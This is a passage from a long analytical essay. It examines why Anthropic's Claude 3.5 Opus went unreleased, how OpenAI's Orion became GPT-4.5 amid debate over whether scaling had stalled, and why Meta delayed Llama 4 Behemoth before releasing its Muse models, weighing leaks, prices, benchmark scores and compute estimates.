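| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.80 | $4 | 1.6 cents |

Suppose 3.5 Opus had been priced the same as Claude 3 Opus and customers sent a million such requests a day. They would pay $300,000 a day for Opus or $60,000 for Sonnet, a difference of $240,000. If Anthropic had Opus write 10 billion tokens of practice solutions for Sonnet, they would cost $750,000 even at the full list price of $75 per million tokens, which is about three days of that difference. Even if Anthropic discarded most of the solutions, the exercise could still pay for itself within weeks.

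Demand for Opus depends on how much better it is than Sonnet, so any improvement to Sonnet that Opus doesn't share makes Opus harder to sell. If Opus solves five more requests per hundred than Sonnet and those hundred requests cost $24 more, each additional solution costs $4.80. That is worth paying to save a programmer an hour, but not to tidy up an email. If distillation then narrows the gap to one request per hundred, each additional solution costs $24.

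List prices are a rough guide to costs, however. Anthropic first priced 3.5 Haiku at four times the price of the previous Haiku, which it said was "to reflect its increase in intelligence", according to Willison. So Opus may have cost much less than five times as much to run as Sonnet. The comparison also leaves out the shortage of chips. A company with a fixed number of chips has to take some from its other models to serve a large one, even a profitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that autumn that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to", according to NDTV's text of the Bloomberg report.

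Lee objects that a company with a dramatically better model would sell it anyway and charge whatever it needed to. OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so some customers were clearly willing to pay high prices. Understanding AI therefore took the absence of 3.5 Opus as strong evidence that the model was not amazing. This is a good argument that Opus didn't have an enormous lead over Sonnet, but it doesn't show that the training run went wrong. A model could perform exactly as its engineers had predicted and still not justify five times the price.

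### What later releases can settle

If 3.5 Opus disappointed because of something specific to that run, such as its data or settings, we would expect a pause and then a better Opus made in a different way, which is consistent with what happened. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that AI companies sometimes train larger models that "needed more than one try to get right", though he was writing about DeepSeek and its American competitors in general and did not name 3.5 Opus. If extra size no longer improved models at all, Anthropic would have had little reason to release another large one, but it did so seven months after the promise of 3.5 Opus disappeared from its list.

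If serving costs explain why Anthropic never released 3.5 Opus, the company should have avoided Opus prices until chips became cheaper or customers richer. But it was still selling Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million output tokens in December 2024, and it later gave Opus 4 the same prices, so it was willing to run an expensive model throughout. The explanation could still hold if 3.5 Opus was considerably larger than Claude 3 Opus, or if it was not enough better than Sonnet to justify the chips needed to run it, but the second possibility is close to what Bloomberg's source said.

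The October upgrade raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, from 33.4 to 49.0 percent at the same price and speed. Distillation from 3.5 Opus would be expected to produce this kind of improvement, but better post-training of any kind could have done so too. Asked about the improvement on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei credited work "across the board", in pretraining as well as post-training, and did not mention a larger model.

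The May 2025 releases are some evidence against the idea that distillation alone kept 3.5 Opus off the market. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day and charged five times as much for Opus, although Sonnet scored 72.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 72.5 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Opus led by 74.9 to 70.0 percent without extended thinking, in which the models reason at length before answering. On the AIME mathematics competition it led by less than one point. Anthropic argued that Opus was better at long tasks with thousands of steps, which these tests hardly measure. Evidently the company will sell a large model with only a small lead on standard tests. Either 3.5 Opus offered less of an advantage than Opus 4 did, or by 2025 Anthropic had changed its view of what customers would pay for.

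Each of these explanations predicts that 3.5 Opus would not come out, so the lack of a release does little to separate them. Its likelihood ratio for a failed run over a deliberate decision to keep a good model in-house is probably not far above 1. Bloomberg's anonymous source makes a failed run somewhat more likely, and Amodei's denial is some evidence against a decision to keep a good model in-house. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had a working model with too small an advantage over Sonnet to justify its cost, and it may or may not have used that model in training the October upgrade.

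That last part is very hard to check from outside. A small model trained on a larger one's answers isn't labeled as such, and a company has commercial reasons to keep its training data secret. Even if Sonnet had not improved in October, a believer in the distillation account could have said the work was unfinished. A clear statement from Anthropic about the October version would help, as would an account from a named engineer who worked on it.

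Whatever happened to 3.5 Opus, Anthropic's models kept improving without it. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the best SWE-bench Verified score of a Sonnet model rose from 33.4 to 72.7 percent, with no change in price. A forecast that 3.5 Opus would be released by the end of 2024 would have been wrong, but its absence did not mean that Anthropic's progress in programming was about to stop.

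## Orion, GPT-4.5 and the dispute over whether scaling had stalled

Unlike Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Opus, OpenAI released the large model that had reportedly disappointed it, so outsiders can compare the leaks about it with published scores and with what its engineers later said in public. OpenAI called the model Orion internally and released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. By then it had become the main evidence in a dispute about scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more computation.

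### The leaks of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly than before. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the main passages. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One thought it might be no better than its predecessors at programming. Six months earlier, Altman had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model.

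He may have had good reason. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, another summary of the leaks, Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training (other accounts say 20 percent). Such an early match is encouraging but a poor guide to the finished model, because loss usually falls more slowly as a run goes on, and the rest of the training could only quadruple the computation used by that point.

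Researchers at OpenAI partly blamed Orion's small gains on a shortage of good text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that the company set up a team under Nick Ryder in response. It also trained Orion partly on material generated by GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. One employee worried that this would make Orion resemble the older models.

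Seetharaman (2024) added dates and costs in a December 20 Wall Street Journal article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes part of it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and each had brought new problems. Griffin (2025), *OpenAI GPT-5 is costing $500 Million per training run and still failing*, is longer than Slashdot's excerpts and matches them almost word for word where they overlap, so its further details probably come from the Journal too, though Griffin may have altered some of them.

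In that longer account, OpenAI tested a new design for Orion in mid-2023 with a run called Arrakis. The run went so slowly that a full-sized one would have taken far too long. After a few smaller runs in early 2024, OpenAI began a large one in May and expected it to last until November. Researchers discovered only after it had begun that the training data was less varied than they had thought, a problem that hadn't shown up in the smaller runs. Starting over would have cost too much, so they searched for more varied data to add during the run. Six months of such training could cost about $500 million in computing alone.

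OpenAI was also paying software engineers and mathematicians to write new training material. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens, and outsiders estimate that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion. Writing that much would take them thousands of years, so this kind of material can only be a small, carefully chosen part of the training data.

Victor and Holmes had earlier reported, in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*, that engineers began work on Arrakis in late 2022 and that it would have let OpenAI run ChatGPT more cheaply. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI also wanted to use the cheaper design for Orion. In that case, one of the "two large runs" may have been an experiment with a new design rather than a failed attempt to train GPT-5.

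### GPT-4.5's scores and price

On February 12, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. He called it the company's last model without a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models like o1 write out before answering. In *The $19.6 billion pivot*, Kahn (2025) took this as an admission that ever larger pretraining no longer improved models enough. Two former employees told him that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5.

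OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) gives scores for the new model, GPT-4o (the company's standard chat model at the time) and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its highest setting.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
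| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing open-source software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, sometimes by a wide margin, so the additional training had clearly improved the model. But o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified. Four months earlier, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 49.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, although companies run that test differently.

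The price made these comparisons worse for OpenAI. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists it as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, put this at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, which implies $2.50 and $10 for the older model. A request with 10,000 input tokens of code and 2,000 output tokens would then cost $1.05 with GPT-4.5 and 4.5 cents with GPT-4o. If the models succeeded on such requests as often as they did on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 would solve about seven more in every hundred, and each extra success would cost OpenAI's customers about $14 more.

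OpenAI said it had not decided whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers in the long term, because the model needed so much computing power. For the first week, only subscribers to the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT could use it. Altman said the company did not have enough chips to serve everyone.

The system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted it within hours. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* confirms that the updated version lacks the line, and Kahn found no explanation for the change. Whether the sentence was true depends on the test, since GPT-4.5 was well ahead of OpenAI's other models on factual questions but far from the best in mathematics. System cards are mostly about safety, so the sentence may only have meant that the model brought no new dangerous abilities. The deletion is weak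 evidence about how training had gone.

### The engineers' account

In April 2025 OpenAI published "Pre-Training GPT-4.5", a recorded discussion with engineers who worked on the model. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-made summary of the discussion with many direct quotations. The engineers said that the project began about two years earlier and that they planned for about a year before training started. They used very large trial runs to look for problems in advance. By the end, the work had involved hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. These dates suggest that the main run started around spring 2024, which fits the leaked date of May.

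No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said this required changes to the software used to train GPT-4. The team also started the run with known, unsolved problems, because waiting for every fix would have delayed it unreasonably. Failures were frequent at first, as is common with new hardware, and became much rarer later. Early on, the team's status page showed an estimated training time of about two years. The estimate fell as the engineers fixed problems and sped up the run.

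One fault crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps. The cause was an error in a simple addition function in PyTorch, the open-source software the engineers were using, and it affected code that few other users would reach. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, this one got the fewest votes. Fixing it also cured several other faults that had seemed unrelated. Asked by the interviewer how often a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, one engineer guessed about half the time.

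The engineers were less specific about whether GPT-4.5 reached its predicted loss, and didn't give the predicted and actual figures. They described predictable loss as a defining feature of the GPT models and said that lower loss had again brought abilities nobody had listed beforehand. As with GPT-4, they measured loss on OpenAI's internal code.

The clearest claim comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked him on release day whether the returns from scaling had begun to shrink. Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns", and said the model's performance matched projections from earlier models. This is weaker evidence than the chart OpenAI published for GPT-4. Chen was also promoting a product, and some of his figures were generous. He said people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o almost 70 percent of the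 time for knowledge work, but the highest preference rate in OpenAI's announcement is 63.2 percent.

The engineers said they were surprised by how differently parts of their method scaled, even if the overall loss matched the forecast. According to a later, more negative leak, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, changes to pretraining that had worked on small models did not work as well on large ones.

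The table compares the main leaks with what OpenAI or its staff said publicly.

| Leak | Public statement | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orion's gain over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3 | The team was aiming for a tenfold step, while a full GPT generation is usually a hundredfold one | They agree, and the smaller step could explain the smaller gain |
| Orion might be no better at programming | GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on both programming tests | The leak was too pessimistic |
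| Good training data was running out | The engineers had become limited by data more than by computation | They agree |
| A large run exposed a data problem that small runs had missed | Some ingredients scaled in unexpected ways, and changes during the run helped | Compatible, but nobody confirmed the data problem |
| At least two large runs fell short | Chen said that stopping and restarting runs is normal for all of OpenAI's models | Possibly different descriptions of the same events |
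| The gain did not justify the cost of running the model | OpenAI might stop offering it to developers | They largely agree |
| OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 | Chen said the name 4.5 matched the size of the step | Unresolved |

The most widely repeated leak, that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, was accurate but is weak evidence that scaling had failed. If a hundredfold increase in computation halves the part of the loss that training can still remove, a tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of it. Even a perfect run would therefore have produced a smaller gain. OpenAI's researchers knew this, so if they expected a GPT-5, they may have hoped that better methods would make up for increasing computation tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

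### A limit, or a change of method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, believed that scaling had reached a limit. He took it as a sign that OpenAI, with billions of dollars and every reason to build GPT-5, still hadn't done so after nearly two years. When GPT-4.5 came out, he called it "a nothing burger". Much of the press agreed that a phase of AI development had ended. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cited enormous costs, scarce data and diminishing returns. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining had levelled off, though he expected progress to come from elsewhere.

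Altman responded by posting, "There is no wall." An OpenAI employee quoted by the Marketing AI Institute insisted that training larger models for longer still worked and that o1 had added a second kind of scaling. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who had defended Claude 3.5 Opus, put "Failures" in quotation marks in their headline about that model and Orion. Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, took them to be hinting that OpenAI, too, was keeping its large model in-house to help train smaller ones.

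Lee thought that companies were changing their method. They had been releasing small models that did surprisingly well, while their large pretraining runs disappointed. Orion, like Claude 3.5 Opus, had not been released, and he took this as a sign that it had no large lead. Two months later OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 at a high price, and it was not dramatically better. Lee was right about the model's quality but had read too much into its absence. The release is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI was holding Orion back to train other models, although a company can sell a model and use it for training at the same time. OpenAI's announcement describes only the reverse, using data from smaller models to help train GPT-4.5.

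Reasoning models are strong evidence against concluding from Orion that AI progress was stalling. According to a leak reported by The Decoder, OpenAI developed both o1 and its successor o3 from GPT-4o, so neither needed a larger pretrained model. They improved mainly through reinforcement learning and by using more computation on each answer. Scores in mathematics kept rising despite the problems with pretraining. The small o3-mini got 87.3 percent on AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o and 36.7 percent for the much larger GPT-4.5.

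Marcus told Kahn that what companies called reasoning was still naive pattern recognition and that the models still made things up. His objection is mainly about reliability, and the published results give it some support. GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37.1 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, and o3-mini got only 15 percent of them right. According to The Decoder, o3 lost some of its ability when OpenAI adapted it for conversation. The more powerful o3-pro reportedly took several minutes and $80 worth of computing to answer the message "Hi, I'm Sam Altman".

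The new method also did not replace all the benefits of pretraining. o3-mini was no better than GPT-4o on multilingual questions, and GPT-4.5 succeeded three times as often as o3-mini on freelance programming jobs. In their April discussion, OpenAI's engineers offered the plausible explanation that pretraining covers almost every subject and tends to improve a model at all of them, whereas reasoning skills may be tied to the areas the model practiced.

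GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits Lee's view best. OpenAI's system card lists the two main GPT-5 models as successors to GPT-4o and o3 and doesn't list GPT-4.5 as a predecessor. The list shows which product replaces which, so it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained them. Marcus could no longer point to GPT-5's absence, but he had been right that making GPT-4 larger would not be enough to produce it. SemiAnalysis had been right that models would keep improving. Leaks before GPT-5's release had again predicted a modest step compared with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet the model was among the best available when it appeared.

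### Why GPT-5 probably used less computation than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the one before. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the AI research organization Epoch AI, says that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain. It argues that GPT-5 broke the pattern because post-training had become a much better use of resources than pretraining.

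Before reasoning models, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million. Epoch estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training would help at least as much and cost another $4 million. In this example, a company using these methods could cut pretraining to about $20 million and get the same performance for $22 million instead of $202 million.

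Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data, and says it varies by test. The $200 million figure is probably also too low for GPT-4.5, since a footnote in the same article suggests the model cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. But the argument depends more on the ratio between the two kinds of spending than on the totals.

OpenAI could have combined the gains from post-training with those from GPT-4.5's larger scale, but Epoch thinks this would have taken too long. Every attempt at a task during reinforcement learning takes more time and computation with a larger model. Engineers also need many good tasks and many experiments to find methods that work. OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were beating its own at programming and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023, so it did as much post-training as it could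 on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have used distillation to make a large model cheaper.

"Less computation" here refers only to the final training run. Epoch cites projections that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. If a larger model wrote some of the smaller one's training data, it is also unclear whether the larger model's training should count toward the smaller one's total.

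Epoch's explanation would hold even if pretraining still improved models exactly as the scaling laws predict, because a company may stop making its models larger when another use of the same chips brings more improvement. Kahn's headline that OpenAI's core strategy had "stopped working" therefore went further than the evidence. GPT-4.5's scores show that more pretraining still helped, but too little to justify its cost when a much cheaper method was available.

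The advantage of post-training was bound to shrink as companies spent more on it. Epoch cites an estimate that this spending was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pretraining spending, it would reach 10 percent after four months and equal pretraining after eight. Tripling it would then cost as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch concluded that OpenAI would return to larger training runs and that GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5, but added that a shortage of good pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this.

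### OpenAI's pretraining since GPT-4o

In late 2025 SemiAnalysis claimed that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed model since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's dismissal of Orion's "failures" a year earlier. GPT-4.5 also looks like a counterexample, because OpenAI finished training it and planned to offer it to most paying ChatGPT users within two weeks. The claim holds only if GPT-4.5, an expensive preview with an uncertain future, does not count as broadly deployed.

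On that reading, the claim is compatible with Epoch's analysis, but the two have different implications. A company that tried and failed to complete a larger run would have a technical problem that its competitors might not share, while a company that chose to use its chips for post-training might have no such problem. GPT-5 could have come from either kind of company. It could even have started from a newly pretrained model, if that model was smaller than GPT-4.5.

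OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. High scores could come from a larger pretraining run or from better post-training, so scores alone cannot confirm Epoch's forecast about GPT-6 or show that OpenAI has returned to larger pretraining runs. Confirming either would require a figure from OpenAI, or a well-supported outside estimate, for the computation used in each stage of training.

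## Llama 4 Behemoth and its repeated delays

Meta published benchmark claims for Llama 4 Behemoth while the model was still training, then apparently never released it, so customers couldn't judge it for themselves as they could with the disappointing model OpenAI sold. On April 5, 2025, Meta released two smaller open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), previewed Behemoth as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" but gave no release date.

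### What Meta published in April 2025

The Llama 4 models were Meta's first to use a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of a model into parts called experts and uses only some of them for each token. Behemoth had 16 experts and nearly 2 trillion parameters, and it used 288 billion of those parameters for each token. The largest Llama 3 model used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token.

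By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the dataset Meta described, it needed about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, only about a third more than Llama 3. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated nearly the same number of operations. At the speed Meta reported, its 32,000 GPUs could have finished pretraining in 48 days without interruptions. The time needed for pretraining therefore probably doesn't explain a delay of many months, especially since Meta was already describing Behemoth's post-training by April.

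Meta also used Behemoth as a teacher for its smaller models. It pretrained Maverick on both the actual next token in each text and the probabilities Behemoth gave to possible next tokens, adjusting the balance between the two as training went on. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" but published no comparison with a Maverick trained without a teacher. It also credited Behemoth with improving Scout, though its technical description mentions only Maverick. Meta confirmed that Behemoth helped train a smaller model, while outsiders can only guess whether Claude 3.5 Opus did.

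Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including GPQA Diamond. Ahmed Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, said the same in a post that Willison quoted. Nobody outside the company could check the claim without access to the model. Meta claimed state-of-the-art results only among non-reasoning models. The small reasoning model o3-mini had already outscored GPT-4.5 on GPQA, so a model could beat GPT-4.5 and still be well behind the best.

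Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on the tests used to score it. A Meta executive said this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to Fortune (2026). Even if every published score was genuine, Meta had chosen which ones to announce. Maverick's high rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, came from what Meta called "an experimental chat version".

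### From April to "fall or later"

On May 15, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it significantly. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, the company first planned to release the model at its developer conference in late April, then in June, and now perhaps in "fall or later". Meta never publicly committed to a date (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*), and it declined to comment on the report. The deadlines it missed were therefore internal, and they are known only from the same leak as the delay itself.

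These accounts of the Journal's report include no scores. Meta's engineers could have found Behemoth disappointing even if it beat GPT-4.5, since GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people. Nusca thought Meta might still release Behemoth earlier by settling for a less capable version, in which case the release date would have depended on the quality Meta was willing to accept.

In July the New York Times reported that Meta might abandon the model. The report, as quoted by Siegler, cited "two people with knowledge of the matter", who said that a few leaders of Meta's new AI lab had discussed developing a closed model instead, which outsiders couldn't download. According to *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by Business Ghana, the Times' sources also said that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of poor internal results, and that testing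 had stopped when the new lab began work. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position on open-source AI was unchanged, but added, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically", which doesn't rule out dropping Behemoth.

Some retellings made the report sound more definite. The summary at the top of Analytics India Magazine's article says Meta is planning to abandon Behemoth, but the article itself says Meta is only considering it. Siegler noted that the debate inside the company was ongoing.

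A change of policy could explain part of the decision. At the end of July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). But Meta could have kept Behemoth closed and sold access to it. If its new leaders preferred to build another model, they probably had a low opinion of Behemoth, although new leaders often like to start over.

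### The proposed causes

That same month, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, gave the most detailed explanation of what went wrong. Their article appeared in SemiAnalysis, which had earlier defended Claude 3.5 Opus and Orion but called Behemoth an "epic fail". They blame poor data, weak leadership and two design choices. They preface these causes with "we believe" and cite no insiders for them, although they mention sources in Meta's infrastructure organization elsewhere in the article.

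One of the design choices was chunked attention. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Chunked attention reduces this computation by dividing the text into blocks and limiting each token to earlier tokens in its own block. Dividing a text into four equal blocks cuts the computation to about a quarter, but the first token in each block has no earlier text to draw on. Some of Behemoth's layers applied attention across blocks, but Patel and colleagues think these were not enough. They think this especially hurt reasoning, since a long chain of thought can extend over several blocks, and that Meta lacked the tests that would have exposed the problem.

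They also criticize how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts. Most such models choose the best experts for each token, which can leave some experts overloaded and others undertrained. According to Patel and colleagues, Behemoth started with the opposite method, called expert choice, in which each expert takes a fixed number of tokens. For example, if each token went to one expert on average, each of 16 experts would take 8,000 tokens from a batch of 128,000. This spreads the work evenly, but some tokens may go to several experts while other tokens go to fewer. The method also works badly once the model is in use, because a model writes one token at a time. If it is answering 16 users at once, its experts have 16 tokens to choose from instead of 128,000. Meta reportedly switched to the usual method partway through training and ended up with a worse model than if it had used that method from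 the start.

Patel and colleagues write that Meta also changed its data during the run, from public collections to pages gathered by its own web crawler, and then had trouble cleaning the pages and removing duplicates. Meta had also changed Llama 3's data mid-run, without apparent harm, so the change alone is not a sign of failure. The article by Patel and colleagues is imprecise about the amount of data, putting Behemoth's needs at "3-4x order of magnitude larger" than Llama 3's, which could mean a few times as much or thousands of times as much. Meta described its new collection as more than double the old one.

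The last part of their explanation is poor management: researchers were pursuing competing ideas, nobody with enough authority chose between them, and some design choices went into the model without proper ablations (experiments that change one feature at a time). The Journal's sources give this some support, since they said senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress on Behemoth. But those executives were responsible for the team, so they weren't neutral.

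Little of this rests on named evidence. Wolfe, in *Llama 4*, argues under his own name that mixture-of-experts models are much harder to train than standard ones, which is relevant because Meta had not released one before. But he is making a general point and doesn't claim to know what happened at Meta. (He also gives Behemoth 128 experts, where Meta gives 16.)

Post-training is the best-supported difficulty, because Meta described it in its own announcement. Its engineers had to "completely overhaul" their methods for a model of Behemoth's size. They discarded 95 percent of their example answers, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuilt the software for reinforcement learning. Meta presented these problems as solved, so they show that the work was hard but not that it failed. The claims about attention and routing are specific enough that outsiders could test them if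 they had the model. Scout and Maverick are public, but testing them may not settle the claims, because Patel and colleagues believe that distillation let these smaller models avoid some of Behemoth's flaws.

### Avocado and Muse Spark

Meta had begun rebuilding its AI organization before the Times' report. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Wang took charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Patel and colleagues put Meta's typical offer to the researchers it was recruiting at $200 million over four years.

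The lab's first flagship was code-named Avocado. In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave its expected debut as "sometime next spring", while other outlets gave the first quarter. On March 12, 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta had postponed it from that month to at least May. In *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026) wrote that a source had told Reuters it would be May or June.

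This leak was more informative than those about Behemoth because it included comparisons with specific competing models. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* quotes the Times' sources as saying that Avocado did better than Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year earlier, but worse than Gemini 3.0, released in November. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini for the company's products. A spokesperson replied that the next model "will be good" but would mainly show how fast Meta was improving.

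Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 27 days after the report and more than three weeks before the earliest release date it gave. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identifies the model as Avocado. Deccan Herald describes it as part of a family that Meta called Avocado internally, so the leak may have been about another model in that family. If not, either the sources had the date wrong or Meta changed its plans. Meta released this next flagship 328 days after the Journal's report about Behemoth.

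Muse Spark was a closed model, but Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Zuckerberg later gave a different reason for a delay. On September 15, 2026, he wrote on X that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a Telugu-language report, reproduces the whole post, which doesn't specify which Muse model he meant or when the delay took place. If he meant Muse Spark, his account is hard to reconcile with the leaks. According to them, the model was delayed because of weak performance and was originally due in March, only weeks before its actual release. Meta may have set an earlier date that never leaked, or needed the time for both reasons. His post was part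 of a public argument over whether AI companies should slow down, and he cited the delay as an example of Meta acting responsibly without being asked.

### One company's failure or a limit on the method

In May 2025 several commentators took Behemoth's delay as a sign of trouble for the whole industry. PYMNTS's *Meta Delays 'Behemoth' AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* suggested that scaling laws might be hitting limits. Niohe, a forum commenter, pointed out that large models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also disappointed, and concluded that there was "some sort of soft or hard wall at this size". Similar trouble at three companies is better evidence of a common obstacle than trouble at one.

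But Behemoth was a poor test of whether more computation still helps, because it used only a third more than its predecessor. At the rate assumed earlier for GPT-4.5, that increase would remove only about 4 percent of the loss that training can still remove. Most of the improvement would have had to come from the new design, better data and post-training. Even if Patel and colleagues are right that Meta used three or four times as much data as for Llama 3, total computation would have been less than three times as large.

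Competitors kept improving while Meta was rebuilding. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 a week after the Journal's report, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. These competitors had technical problems too. Patel and colleagues claim, again without a source, that OpenAI found out midway through training GPT-4.5 that parts of the internal code it used to measure loss came from public code, and that the model had memorized some of what it seemed to have worked out. OpenAI still finished and released the model.

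Meta compares even less favorably with Chinese companies. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models released at about the same time, on most benchmarks. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark narrowly led on some benchmarks, including a hard set of health questions on which it scored 42.8 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 40.1 percent. Kan and colleagues consider Chinese companies too short of chips to reach the frontier, whereas Meta could afford almost any number. A limit on scaling can't explain why companies with less computing power had better models.

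Meta's later claims also suggest that its old methods were at fault. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, though some of that gain must reflect a year of progress across the industry. Meta also described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it tests its methods on each model before training a larger one. Patel and colleagues had criticized Llama 4's team for managing this kind of testing badly.

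The commentators who suspected that scaling had hit a wall were partly right. Behemoth, like GPT-4.5, was a very large model, and Meta compared it with other non-reasoning models at a time when reinforcement learning was improving smaller models far more cheaply. The rivals that pulled ahead did so largely with reasoning models. Their success shows that the industry had a cheaper way to improve models, which Meta was slow to adopt, but not that a well-made Behemoth would have been worth its cost. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues judged Meta "very far behind" on reinforcement learning.

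Meta was still behind a year later, by a smaller margin. Kan and colleagues briefly tested Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026 and judged it roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, for general work as an agent. They wrote that they would not move any of their own work to it. When Meta released version 1.3 in September, Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

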